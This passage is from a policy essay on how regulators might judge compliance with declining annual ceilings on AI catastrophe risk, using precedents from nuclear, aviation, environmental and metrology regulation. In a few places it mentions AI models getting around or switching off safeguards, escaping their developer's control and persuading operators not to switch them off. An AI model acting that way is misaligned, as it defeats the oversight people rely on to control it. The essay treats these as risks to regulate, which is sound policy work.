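Here σ is the standard deviation of the bell curve, and the 95th percentile of any bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above its middle. An error factor of 10 makes σ about 1.4 and the mean 2.7 times the median. An error factor of 100 makes σ about 2.8 and the mean 50 times the median. The next table gives risks per 100,000, so the ceiling appears as 10.

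| Error factor | Median | Mean | 95% upper bound | Rules the company passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 5.3 | 20 | median and mean |
| 100 | 2 | 92 | 200 | median only |

The formula gives a mean of 101 for the bottom row. The table's value is lower because a lognormal curve assigns a tiny probability to impossible risks above 1, which the table counts as exactly 1.

The two rows describe companies with the same best guess, but the second company knows far less about its risk. Under the illustrative schedule, whose ceilings halve every year, the first company could operate for three years under the upper-bound rule, five under the mean rule and six under the median rule, if its estimates stayed the same. The second would fail the upper-bound rule immediately and the mean rule in year 2, but could also operate for six years under the median rule.

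The mean can be a stricter test than the upper bound. The mean of a lognormal risk exceeds its 95th percentile once the error factor passes about 224, if one ignores the cap at a probability of 1. The mean also exceeds the upper bound for the colleague who gave the one alarming model in ten a 4% chance instead of 10%. This colleague's 95th percentile is one in a million, because the alarming model's 4% chance lies entirely within the 5% above that bound, but the mean is 41 in a million.

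The upper bound can exceed the mean, but only by a limited factor. For a lognormal risk, it is never more than 3.9 times the mean, whatever the error factor. On a schedule that halves every year, that difference equals less than two years of reductions. For any distribution, the upper bound can't be more than 20 times the mean, because a 5% chance of a larger risk would by itself raise the mean above its stated value. The mean, however, can be any multiple of the median. Choosing between the mean and the upper bound therefore matters less than choosing either of them over the median.

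### Why the total depends on the mean

One of the two experts who answered 2% was sure of that figure, and the other saw a 10% chance that the risk was 20%. Their upper bounds differed tenfold, and their medians were 2% and practically zero. Unlike the upper bound and the median, the mean reflects that both experts saw the same 2% chance of a catastrophe, and therefore the same expected harm.

Means can also be added. If the mean risk is below the ceiling every year, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is at most the sum of the ceilings, which is the risk budget. This holds whether the risks in different years are independent or all depend on the same unknown fact. Means can be added across companies too, so if ten companies each keep their mean risk below a tenth of the ceiling, the mean of their combined risk is below the ceiling.

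Percentiles don't add up in this way. Suppose each year's new models have an independent 4% chance of a hidden flaw that makes that year's risk 1%, and otherwise carry no risk. The median and the 95% upper bound are zero every year, so a regulator using either would approve every model. But over twenty years there is a 56% chance of at least one flawed year, and the expected total risk is 0.8%, four times the illustrative schedule's all-time budget. The mean is one in 2,500 a year, so a regulator using the mean rule would object in year 3.

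Adding yearly upper bounds can also exaggerate the total. If the chance of a flaw were 10% a year instead of 4%, the upper bound would be 1% every year, which adds up to 20% over twenty years. The actual 95% upper bound on the total would be 4%, because it is very unlikely that more than four of the twenty years would be flawed.

Percentiles add up across years if the errors are perfectly linked, meaning that a risk near the top of its range in one year is near the top in every year. A persistent mistake in the analysis comes close to this. Even then, keeping the sum of the upper bounds within the budget leaves a 5% chance that the total is higher, with no limit on how much higher. A legislature that wants its schedule to guarantee a finite total therefore has to state the ceilings as limits on the mean.

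### Who has to supply the evidence

Advocates of the upper bound can accept all this and still object that a rule based on the mean requires too little of the company. Under the upper-bound rule, uncertainty counts against the company, which must show that high risks are unlikely before it may proceed. If nobody has studied a system, the range of possible risks is wide, so the upper bound is high and the company may not proceed.

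The upper-bound rule also gives companies a stronger reason to investigate. Further study might raise or lower a company's mean, but the expected change is zero, because a company that expected a lower figure should already have adopted it. A study that leaves the mean unchanged can still reduce the upper bound. If the better-informed company in the example kept its mean of 5.3 in 100,000 and narrowed its error factor from 10 to 2, its upper bound would fall from 20 to just under 10 in 100,000, which is low enough to pass.

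Companies may also underestimate the risk. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that a company can use the subjectivity of risk estimation to get the result it wants, with "an added veneer of plausibility". To get a low median, a company only has to give the model it prefers slightly more than a 50% chance of being right. To get a low 95% upper bound, it has to argue that all the models implying high risk together have less than a 5% chance of being right, which is much harder to defend.

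But a company can also understate its uncertainty. If the less-informed company in the example claimed an error factor of 10 instead of 100, its upper bound would fall tenfold and its mean seventeenfold, even though its best guess stayed the same. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, since the width of an expert's range in the ransomware study was a poor guide to the expert's likely error. The upper bound therefore gives little protection against low estimates unless someone other than the company judges how wide the range should be.

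The Centre's researchers suggest that regulators verify companies' estimates or require more assessors, including outside ones. They also suggest dividing the question so that one person estimates how much an AI system would help someone plan a biological attack, another how much it would help them acquire the material, and so on. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily manipulate the overall estimate. These measures would make any of the three rules more trustworthy.

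### Objections to each rule

The main objection to the mean is that it depends on possibilities nobody can measure. In the example with an error factor of 100, about 65% of the mean comes from the worst 1% of the range, where the annual risk is above 1.3%. If the analyst decided that no annual risk above 1% was credible and counted anything higher as 1%, the mean would fall from 92 to about 42 in 100,000. The median and the upper bound would not change. Two analysts with the same data could easily differ this much about the top of the range, and no test would show which was right.

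This is a serious practical problem, but the far end of the range still matters. If most of the danger lies in unlikely possibilities, a rule that ignores them misses most of the danger. The upper bound can also be more sensitive than the mean to small changes in a model's probability. When the probability of the alarming model among the ten rises from 4% to 6%, the mean goes from 41 to 61 in a million, while the upper bound jumps from one in a million to one in 1,000. Nobody can tell a 4% chance from a 6% chance here, so a company and its regulator could argue endlessly about whether the model's probability is above or below the cutoff.

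The upper-bound rule can also forbid safe systems. A company with an error factor of 100 would need a median estimate below one in a million to satisfy a ceiling of one in 10,000. If its median were five in a million and that were the true risk, the regulator would block a system twenty times safer than the law required. Patients, customers and the company would lose any benefits of the system until somebody narrowed the uncertainty, which may take years or prove impossible.

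The choice of confidence level is also a value judgment. With an error factor of 10, the company in the example is about 87% confident that its risk is below the ceiling, so it would pass if judged by an 85% upper bound and fail if judged by a 90% one. Statistical theory doesn't determine which to use. If a regulator wants to minimize the expected harm from wrong decisions, 95% is the right level when wrongly approving a system is 19 times as bad as wrongly refusing one, because a 5% chance of the first error is then as bad as a 95% chance of the second. Many people would put the ratio far higher than 19 when the possible harm is human extinction.

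The Centre's researchers describe this as a choice between false negatives, which let dangerous systems through, and false positives, which block safe ones. They recommend a larger margin of safety when the harm is more serious and harder to reverse. Legislators can build that caution into the ceiling instead of the rule for judging compliance. For example, the Dutch nuclear limits cited in the same paper lower the permitted probability of an accident a hundredfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold. A regulator could then apply the mean rule to the stricter ceiling, which would keep the total finite and make the degree of caution visible.

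The median is the hardest of the three to justify. A company could think there was a 49% chance that its system was certain to destroy humanity this year and a 51% chance that it posed no risk, and it would still report a median of zero. Companies would gain nothing from better evidence unless it moved the median, and they wouldn't be penalized for ignorance. Annual medians also can't be added to give the median risk over several years, and a median has no fixed relation to expected harm.

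The median is useful for summarizing the answers of many forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians for its panels, which keeps one careless or extreme answer from distorting the result. This is sensible if the outlying answers are mistakes. But when they are possibilities that a well-informed analyst takes seriously, discarding them leaves out the risk that a catastrophe ceiling is meant to limit. A regulator who uses a panel should therefore ask each member for a full range, or at least a mean, instead of judging compliance by the median answer.

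### Mean values in nuclear regulation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judges compliance by the mean estimate. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174, revised in 2018, covers changes that a nuclear plant's owner wants to make to the plant's license conditions. The owner uses a model of possible accidents to calculate how much the change would raise the frequency of damage to the reactor core. The NRC will consider an increase of less than one in a million per reactor-year without a calculation of the plant's total core damage frequency. For an increase between one in a million and one in 100,000, the owner must reasonably show that the total is below one in 10,000. The NRC would not normally consider a larger increase. For accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material early on, each of these figures is one-tenth as large.

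The owner compares these limits with mean values, calculated by carrying the uncertainty about every input through the model. The NRC says means are the appropriate measure because of how it developed the limits. It also says that adding the means for different hazards, such as fires, floods and earthquakes, is "mathematically correct" because the hazards are independent, but expected frequencies can be added even when hazards are not independent.

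Carrying uncertainty through the model matters when several parts share the same uncertain failure probability. Suppose a dangerous accident requires two identical valves to fail, and their failure probability is uncertain with an error factor of 10. If the probability is high for one valve, it is high for the other too, so the mean probability that both fail is about seven times the product of their mean failure probabilities. The NRC therefore expects owners to account for this effect or show that it is unimportant.

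The NRC acknowledges that a mean does not cover everything. It considers uncertainty about the inputs well understood, but says that doubts about the model, and about hazards the model leaves out, can't be handled so formally. The size of the missing hazards' contribution is difficult or impossible to estimate. The owner must therefore show that other reasonable assumptions would not change the conclusion significantly, with stronger arguments the closer the result is to the limit. If the calculated risk is far below the limit, a simple worst-case calculation may be enough.

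The NRC treats the limits as approximate. The lines between acceptable and unacceptable regions in its charts are "intentionally blurry", and officials also consider safety margins, backup systems and plans for monitoring the plant. But when owners approve a change themselves, they may not treat the guideline as met if their figure exceeds it. The researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI similarly want AI risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them as long as the estimates are unreliable.

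This approach works for reactors partly because the calculated means are based on many years of data about pumps, valves and operators, and because the doubts not covered by the means are small enough for experts to judge. For AI catastrophe, those doubts make up most of the uncertainty, so a mean that covered only the inputs an AI company could quantify would leave out most of the risk. An AI regulator who copied the nuclear rule would have to require that the mean include the chance that the risk model is wrong.

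### Upper limits at polluted sites

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chose an upper bound for its Superfund program, which cleans up polluted land. Assessors have to estimate how much of a chemical people at a site are exposed to from a limited number of soil samples. EPA's *Supplemental Guidance to RAGS* (1992) instructs them to use the 95% upper confidence limit of the average concentration, because this gives "reasonable confidence that the true site average will not be underestimated".

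This rule combines an average with an upper bound. The EPA averages the concentration across a site because a person who moves around it over many years is exposed to something like the average. Assessors have taken only some samples, so the true average is uncertain, and the EPA uses an upper bound on it. In the terms used earlier, the rule averages over randomness and uses an upper bound to allow for lack of knowledge. An annual probability of AI catastrophe already averages over randomness, so the equivalent rule for AI would use an upper bound on that probability.

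Suppose the samples at a site average 100 milligrams of a pollutant per kilogram of soil, with a standard deviation of 100. With five samples, the usual formula for bell-shaped data gives an upper limit of 195. With fifty samples and the same average and spread, the limit is 124. If a cleanup were required when the upper limit exceeded 150, the owner could avoid it by paying for 45 more samples, provided the additional results were no worse. Supporters of upper bounds want to reward better evidence in this way.

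The limit was harder to calculate than to require. The agency's main risk manual already called for the 95% limit before the 1992 bulletin appeared, and staff formed a team in 1991 to work out the method, according to the memo attached to EPA's *Calculating the Concentration Term*. A later EPA issue paper reported new doubts about the recommended formula for lognormal data, and focused on sites where a few samples have much higher concentrations than the rest. Estimates of AI risk are skewed in the same way, and assessors have nothing like soil samples to check them against.

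### Guard bands in measurement

Measurement scientists face the same choice when they test products. A guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2012) explains how to decide whether an item meets a specification when the measurement is uncertain. Under the simplest rule, an inspector accepts any item whose measured value is within the limit. If the value is at the limit, the chance of a wrong decision is about 50%. Buyers and sellers who use this rule therefore usually agree on a maximum uncertainty first. For example, when officials check measuring instruments, they may require the uncertainty (two standard deviations) to be no more than a third of the permitted error.

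A stricter inspector sets the acceptance limit inside the true limit, leaving a gap called a guard band. The gap is often two standard deviations of the measurement error. If the errors are normally distributed, an item that passes then has at most a 2.3% chance of being outside the true limit. This is an upper-bound rule with a confidence level of almost 98%.

The JCGM calculates how many good items a guard band rejects, using electrical resistors as an example. Of every 100 resistors a machine makes, 10 don't meet the specification. An inspector who uses a narrow guard band accepts 84, including one bad one, and rejects 16, including seven good ones. The manufacturer tolerates the loss of seven good resistors because it reduces the share of bad ones sold from 10% to about 1%. An AI regulator would make the same trade with much more valuable systems, and would have no better instrument to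 reveal later which refusals were mistakes.

The guard band can also go above the limit, which puts the burden of proof on the enforcer. Police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a speed limit of 100 kilometers per hour, using a radar with a 2% standard uncertainty, should issue a ticket only if the radar measures 107 or more. If an AI regulator had to prove with 95% confidence that a system exceeded a ceiling of one in 10,000 before it could intervene, it could act only when the median estimate was above one in 1,000, given an error factor of 10. With an error factor of 100, the median would have to be above one in 100, so greater uncertainty would allow a system with a higher estimated risk to remain in use.

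Guard bands stop working when the uncertainty is too large relative to the limit. If the standard uncertainty is a quarter of the distance between a specification's lower and upper limits, only measurements in about the middle tenth of that range show with 95% confidence that the item conforms. In another of the JCGM's examples, a factory's waste water may contain no more than 10 nanograms of mercury per liter. With an uncertainty of 2 nanograms, the inspector would accept readings up to 8. With an uncertainty of 10, only a reading of zero would pass, and with any larger uncertainty, even mercury-free water would fail.

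A risk ceiling resembles the mercury limit, since a probability can't be below zero. The problem doesn't appear in the lognormal example because the uncertainty there shrinks in proportion to the median, so a low enough median always passes. Doubt about the analysis itself doesn't shrink in this way. In the earlier example, the 5% chance that the analysis was wrong added one in 2,000 to the mean, so no result from the analysis could satisfy the mean rule once the ceiling fell below one in 2,000. The 95% upper bound would be just as hard to satisfy if the chance of a mistake were slightly above 5%, but it would not reflect the possible mistake at all if the chance were slightly below.

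For AI, a regulator could combine a test of the mean with the JCGM's maximum on uncertainty. It could require the mean to be below the ceiling, which protects the total, and reject any estimate with an error factor above some maximum, such as 10. A company could then not meet the ceiling with an unsupported low guess. But the guard bands and the maximum cover only known measurement error. The JCGM explicitly sets aside risks that nobody has analyzed, which the NRC finds difficult or impossible to quantify.

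### The safety margin in the EU code

The European Union's code for general-purpose AI comes closer than any other AI rule to addressing the choice between a central estimate and an upper bound, because it requires a safety margin. The European Commission specifies that the margin must account for changes in the source of the risk, such as a model becoming more capable after the assessment. It must also account for weaknesses in the assessment, such as tests that failed to bring out everything the model could do, and for the past accuracy of similar assessments. Finally, it must allow for the possibility that people or the model itself will get around safeguards or switch them off.

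In spirit, this is a guard band on the cautious side. A company may proceed only after determining that the risk is acceptable with the margin included, so the burden of proof is on the company. One of the code's opening recitals also invokes the precautionary principle, particularly for risks where the data don't yet allow a complete assessment. The requirement to consider past accuracy is especially useful because it could give the margin a basis in evidence. If some of a company's earlier predictions had been wrong by a factor of 20, an assessor could question a smaller margin.

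But the margin only has to be "appropriate". The code gives no number, confidence level or method for calculating it. It also leaves open what the margin applies to. Companies must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the official text (European Commission, 2025) lets them express the result as a probability distribution, a score such as "moderate", or a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high impact". A company that chose a distribution would still not know whether to compare its median, mean or 95th percentile with the limit, and a score has none of these.

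Two companies with identical evidence could therefore use very different margins and both call them appropriate. The European AI Office, which oversees the code, can at least see the difference, because each company must send it a report before releasing a model. The report must justify the decision, give details of the margin, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For its most capable models, a company must generally update the report every six months. Over time the office could compare these reports and insist on a common standard. The Commission has had the power to demand information and recall models since August 2026, but companies may also comply with the law by appropriate methods other than following the code, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

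Because the code's risk tiers must be based on capabilities, most margins will probably be set on test results. For instance, a company might decide that a model reaches a dangerous tier when it solves 60% of a set of hacking problems, and start applying the stricter safeguards at 50%. This margin makes a model less likely to reach the tier unnoticed. But nobody knows whether ten percentage points on a test correspond to a twofold or a hundredfold difference in the annual probability of a catastrophe.

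## Whether a ceiling smaller than its uncertainty can be enforced

A legislature might wonder whether an annual risk ceiling of one in 16,000 is worth enacting if nobody knows what test margin would keep the risk below it. The argument against enacting it has four steps.

1. A regulator can enforce a limit only if it can tell breaches from compliance.
2. To tell them apart, it needs an estimate of the risk whose uncertainty is smaller than the limit.
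3. A declining schedule eventually sets limits smaller than the uncertainty.
4. From then on, nobody can enforce the schedule.

Suppose the true annual risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. The chance of a decade without such a catastrophe would be 99.9% at the lower risk and 90.4% at the higher one. A regulator who initially considered the two equally likely would therefore be only 52% confident that the risk was the lower one after a decade without a catastrophe.

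The scheduled ceilings will almost certainly fall below the level of risk anyone can measure. The argument that they therefore can't be enforced is weaker, because it rests on a weak assumption about what a regulator has to know and leaves out who has the burden of proof.

### Breaches large enough to prove

A very uncertain risk estimate is good enough to show compliance with a ceiling, as long as the uncertainty is small compared with the gap between the risk and the ceiling. For example, nobody has measured the annual risk that pocket calculators will wipe out humanity, and any honest estimate would be uncertain by many orders of magnitude, but calculators plainly comply with a ceiling of one in a billion.

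With lognormal uncertainty and an error factor of 100, a regulator can be 95% confident that a system complies if the median estimate is below a hundredth of the ceiling, and 95% confident of a breach if the median is above 100 times the ceiling.

| Year | Ceiling | Regulator can show compliance if the median is below | Regulator can show a breach if the median is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
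| 5 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 160 |
| 8 | 1 in 128,000 | 1 in 12.8 million | 1 in 1,280 |
| 14 | 1 in 8.2 million | 1 in 819 million | 1 in 82,000 |

The regulator can't tell whether a risk between the two figures in a row breaches the ceiling. But both figures fall as the ceilings fall, so a risk that stays the same eventually becomes a provable breach. A regulator who accepted Hubinger's estimate of one in 95 could show a breach in year 5. With the LEAP experts' estimate of one in 1,200, the regulator couldn't show one until year 8, and with the skeptical group's one in 65,000, not until year 14.

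This is of limited help, because a court would have to accept both the median and the error factor, and a company's lawyers would dispute both. The forecasts also cover the whole world and don't identify which company is responsible. If companies did halve their risk every year, they would stay at the same distance from the ceiling, and the regulator could remain unsure forever whether they comply.

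Regulators can catch some breaches without estimating the total risk. Suppose a company's case for compliance relies on a filter that blocks 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, and an inspector finds the filter switched off. Then 100 times as many dangerous requests are getting through as the company assumed, and the inspector can reject its case without knowing the risk before or after. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers was a partial failure of this kind. An inspector has no such evidence against a company whose safeguards all work as described but whose risk is still ten times the ceiling.

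### Who has to prove it

A regulator doesn't need to know the risk if the law makes companies prove that they comply. The offense is then operating without an adequate demonstration, and a regulator can tell whether it has received one. Even a ceiling below the verification limit can be enforced this way, but it would work as a ban because no company could produce the demonstration.

The ban's start date would depend on how low a risk the evidence could demonstrate. If the best evidence could show that annual risk was no higher than one in 10,000, companies could operate through year 4 of the illustrative schedule, when the ceiling is one in 8,000. They would have to stop in year 5, even if their models had not changed. Each tenfold reduction in the risk they could demonstrate would give them another three or four years.

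People who want AI development to stop until someone can show that it is safe would consider this the right result. But legislators who voted for the schedule expecting companies to meet it would have enacted a moratorium without debating one. The moratorium would also bind only companies within their jurisdiction. People who had already downloaded a model could keep running it, so the risk might stay above the ceiling even when there was no one left to penalize.

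If the government has to prove a breach instead, the same poor evidence will rarely be enough, so the law allows almost everything.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 puts the burden on the government, though it contains no numerical ceiling on risk. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed in June that governments have legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments, and the draft, which Politico published on 16 October, put such ideas into legislative language. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's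 control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the department would also have to make its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of *not* blocking it.

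"Imminent" is hard to compare with a ceiling because it has no number attached. If a court took it to mean even a 10% chance within the year, the government could act only against a risk at least 100 times the year-1 ceiling and 1,600 times the year-5 ceiling. This comparison is rough because the draft covers events with a few dozen victims. Those are far more likely than extinction, so a court might block a model whose existential risk was well below 10%.

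Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft as an attempt at a reasonable balance. Cimino argued that courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. Cimino also accepted that the standard must not be so high that the government never uses the power when it needs to. The government would keep its other national security powers and its export controls. Cimino compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical hazards.

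Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that those are ordinary dangers, where a court can weigh harms against benefits, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. Even under workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary order without notifying the employer first. Mowshowitz takes the potential for abuse seriously but wants the government to be able to take a model down before arguing the case, with a quick way for the company to challenge the order in court.

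A law could require the government to have some evidence of danger, such as a failed safeguard or an evaluator's warning, before suspending a model, and then require the company to show that it could safely resume. A very low ceiling would then no longer ban every model from the start. But a suspended company would still be unable to show that its risk was below the ceiling, so the law would need a weaker standard for lifting a suspension.

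Requiring companies to prove compliance also achieves little if they can choose a lenient evaluator. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would certify themselves, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two members of the House introduced in July, does set licensing requirements. Hashim considers Anthropic's draft better than that bill on company security and on handling models that escape containment, but notes that the draft would never let the Commerce Department define what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could add a risk ceiling later. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the provisions on state law and says it is open to discussing the rest.

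### Low numbers that nobody believes

A company that has to show a tiny risk or shut down has a strong incentive to produce a tiny number, and it can easily do so. If six safeguards each fail one time in ten, the company can multiply the rates and report a combined failure rate of one in a million. But if a single trick defeats all six, the real rate is one in ten.

The same fear is common among software engineers. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that some practitioners they respected were "dead set against" stating probabilities for design faults, because they thought demanding such figures wasted resources and tempted people to delude themselves. For AI, an honest company that reported a risk of one in 1,000 could lose its license while a competitor with a riskier system kept its license because its analyst found a way to justify a lower figure. Officials who accepted the competitor's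 figure might stop looking for the danger.

Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper also considered the objection that a requirement too strict to use in certifying a product does more to prepare for future litigation than to protect anyone. They answered that a computer's requirement usually comes from a risk assessment of the whole aircraft or plant. If nobody can show that the computer meets its requirement, the aircraft hasn't been shown to meet its own, and removing the computer's requirement wouldn't change that. They said analysts should at least calculate how much the overall risk would rise if the computer were less reliable than assumed.

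They also replied to the fear of self-delusion by arguing that stating probabilities has a benefit here, since a careful probabilistic argument will sometimes show that there is little reason to be confident in a system before anyone uses it. The benefit depends on reporting the confidence along with the claim. A regulator learns almost nothing from "one in a million" unless it comes with an admission such as "we are 30% sure of it."

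An unverifiable target can still influence design. A developer aiming for a risk of one in 100 might be satisfied with a single good safeguard, but a developer aiming for one in a million has to consider what happens when that safeguard fails. Littlewood and Strigini recommended putting safety-critical functions into separate, simple subsystems, reusing designs with a known record and avoiding unnecessary complexity. These measures make a system safer and easier to check. But the target doesn't help if the company can meet it by changing the analysis instead of the design, so regulators in other industries have usually added rules that don't depend on the number.

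### Aviation kept the number and changed the proof

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours began with accident statistics. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, failures of aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of accidents, or four in every 10 million flight-hours. The objective became fewer than one such accident in 10 million flight-hours. A large aircraft was assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and each was given an equal share of that limit, or one in a billion per hour.

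Part of this target can therefore be checked against experience. Littlewood and Strigini's example fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies about 100 million hours in 30 years. At one accident per 10 million hours, system failures would cause about ten accidents in that time, so a rate several times higher would show in the records. Nobody could check the share of the target allotted to a single failure condition in this way.

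The US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance for manufacturers of large airplanes is *System Design and Analysis* (2024). A catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen during the entire operational life of all airplanes of that type. The guidance translates this into a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour, though a calculated figure up to three times higher can still pass. *System Design and Analysis* describes these numbers as guidelines and warns that a calculation is generally insufficient by itself because the analysis is too uncertain.

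Manufacturers must also assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and design the airplane so that the failure isn't catastrophic. Even if a company calculates that a valve will fail once in a trillion hours, it normally still needs a design that survives the failure. This rule protects passengers if the calculation is wrong.

The industry gave up on the calculation for software. According to the software standard, as quoted by Littlewood and Strigini, the available methods don't give results trustworthy enough for this purpose, so the standard sets no numerical requirement for software errors. Developers instead follow a prescribed process of planning, checking and testing, which the FAA says increases confidence that they have found and corrected their mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that regulators require a very low failure probability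 and, because nobody can prove it, accept "some other, insufficient method" of certification.

The FAA has occasionally dropped the numerical probability limit. It exempts some evacuation equipment from the requirement because emergency evacuations vary so much that nobody can determine the probability of the relevant failures. It asks for particular design features or reliability tests instead.

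Aviation, then, kept its numerical ceiling and kept flying aircraft without proof that they met it. The safety record suggests that this was a good decision. But new aircraft mostly develop from older ones, and investigators learn from every crash. An AI developer that followed an equally strict process would have no record showing that the process worked for systems like its own, and could not learn from an existential catastrophe. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that even in software engineering there was little hard evidence about how well the recommended practices worked. For instance, nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

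### Sizewell B moved the requirement

Sizewell B is the British reactor whose licensing prompted the work of Bishop and colleagues. Its main protection system relied on software and was originally required to fail no more than once in every 10,000 demands. The evidence included the quality of the development process, testing, and analysis of the finished program, but industry experts could not agree that it supported this claim with enough confidence, and the requirement was changed.

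The reactor also had a simpler, hardware-based protection system as a backup. Reviewers re-examined the safety case for the whole plant and found that it would still hold if the software failed once in 1,000 demands, partly because they could make a stronger claim for the hardware. Suppose, for illustration, that the software fails once in 1,000 demands and the hardware once in 10,000. If they fail independently, both fail together once in 10 million demands. Swapping the two failure rates would give the same result.

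Regulators accepted the plant on the basis of the revised figure and mainly qualitative evidence. After licensing, engineers ran extensive realistic tests, which supported a rate of one failure in 1,000 demands with high confidence. Supporting that figure at 99% confidence takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, a tenth of the number the original requirement would have needed.

The requirement for one component was relaxed, but the plant still had to meet its safety case. Bishop and colleagues note, however, that nobody had clear answers about how confident the assessors were in the one in 1,000 figure, how confident the regulator needed them to be, or what to do about the remaining doubt.

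British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s made this approach a general rule. Designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to make the plant safe even if the software failed that often. Littlewood and Strigini presented this as a way to avoid the verification problem rather than solve it.

Requirements still got stricter. By 2011 the limit for the protection system of a proposed British reactor was one failure in a billion demands, compared with one in 10 million for Sizewell B (apparently counting both of its systems together). Littlewood and Strigini found it discouraging that the requirement had tightened a hundredfold in 20 years without matching progress in checking whether systems met it. An AI ceiling that halved every year would tighten a hundredfold within seven years.

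To follow Sizewell B's approach, an AI regulator would need something outside the AI system that could prevent the catastrophe and was simple enough to test separately. A reactor's protection system has one well-defined job, shutting the reactor down. Nobody has found a comparable backup safeguard against a model that thieves have copied, or one that has persuaded its operators not to switch it off.

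### Mars missions and drinking water

Space agencies once used something very close to a risk budget. In the 1960s the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, set a limit of one in 1,000 on the probability that microbes from Earth would contaminate Mars during the whole period of its biological exploration. Spacefaring countries shared this total and divided it among their missions. Engineers estimated each mission's probability by multiplying the number of microbes on board by the chances that one would survive the journey, escape from the spacecraft and grow on Mars.

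Nobody knew the chance of microbial growth, and estimates differed by many orders of magnitude, so a mission's calculated risk depended largely on which estimate its planners used. The estimates fell sharply after spacecraft found Mars to be more hostile to life than many scientists had hoped, and an identical lander would then have used much less of the risk budget. In 1984 COSPAR switched to categories that set precautions according to a mission's destination and purpose. Later rules limit the number of bacterial spores on a Mars lander, which technicians can estimate by swabbing it. Missions to icy moons such as Europa still had to meet a limit of one in 10,000 on the probability of contaminating an ocean.

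COSPAR replaced its numerical ceiling on the risk of contaminating Mars with spore counts, and missions continued. Counting spores is a good substitute because a lander that carries no microbes can't contaminate Mars. AI developers have nothing similar to count that would cover every path to a catastrophe. COSPAR also relaxed its approach after the evidence had become more reassuring, which may not happen with AI. Contaminating Mars could ruin the search for life there, but it would not end life on Earth.

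Under US drinking-water law, the EPA sets a health goal for each contaminant and an enforceable limit as close to that goal as is feasible. The goal is zero for many substances that cause cancer. Feasibility depends partly on the lowest concentration that laboratories can reliably measure in routine work. In 2024 the EPA set a goal of zero for PFOA and PFOS, two long-lasting industrial chemicals, and set the limit for each at the lowest reliably measurable level, four parts per trillion. When reliable measurement isn't feasible, the law lets the EPA require a water treatment method instead.

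The enforceable limit is set at what can be proved, but the stricter goal remains in law, and the limit can fall as laboratories improve. A legislature could treat AI the same way, keeping the declining schedule as a goal and setting the enforceable ceiling at the lowest level of risk that can be verified.

AI catastrophe risk can't be verified nearly as finely as PFOA in water, which can be measured in parts per trillion. Four years without a catastrophe show only that the risk is below 53% a year, and no legislature would enact that as a ceiling. If the ceiling fell only as fast as the record allowed, the yearly ceilings would add up without limit. PFOA also differs because a water company that finds too much of it can fix the problem before most of the harm is done, since the danger comes from drinking the water for years.

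### Three ways to proceed

Littlewood and Strigini offered three options for a system whose safety requirement nobody can verify. Society can decide not to deploy it, deploy it with limited confidence that it meets the requirement, or openly set a weaker requirement.

Not deploying is the only option that keeps both the ceiling and the demand for proof. The case for it is strongest when the possible harm is irreversible, but also depends on what people would lose without the system. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of a surgical robot, which might reduce the risk to patients even if it were only moderately reliable, because human surgeons make mistakes. An AI system that reads medical scans could be defended the same way. This argument is harder to make for a system that poses an existential risk, because the natural risk of extinction is below one in 870,000 a year. A defender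 would have to argue that the AI reduces some larger danger, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

Aviation deploys software with limited confidence, as AI companies do now. Requiring companies to state their confidence would be more honest. After Sizewell B was licensed, a British study group discussed adding a rule on confidence to the principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. Assessors would also have to be as confident as reasonably practicable that the risk was that low. Nobody had formally adopted the idea by the time Bishop and colleagues described it. Under such a rule, an AI company could report that it was 60% confident of meeting the year-5 ceiling and explain why it could not be more confident. The ceilings would then no longer limit the total risk, because there could be a 40% chance that the risk was above the ceiling, with no limit on how far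 above.

A weaker requirement would limit the total risk only if it also kept falling. If the ceiling stayed at the year-4 figure of one in 8,000, the next 50 years would allow another 0.6%, three times what the illustrative schedule allows for all time. Littlewood and Strigini saw an advantage in stating such a figure openly, because the decision then becomes a political one about how much risk is acceptable, and nobody has to claim more than the technical evidence can prove.

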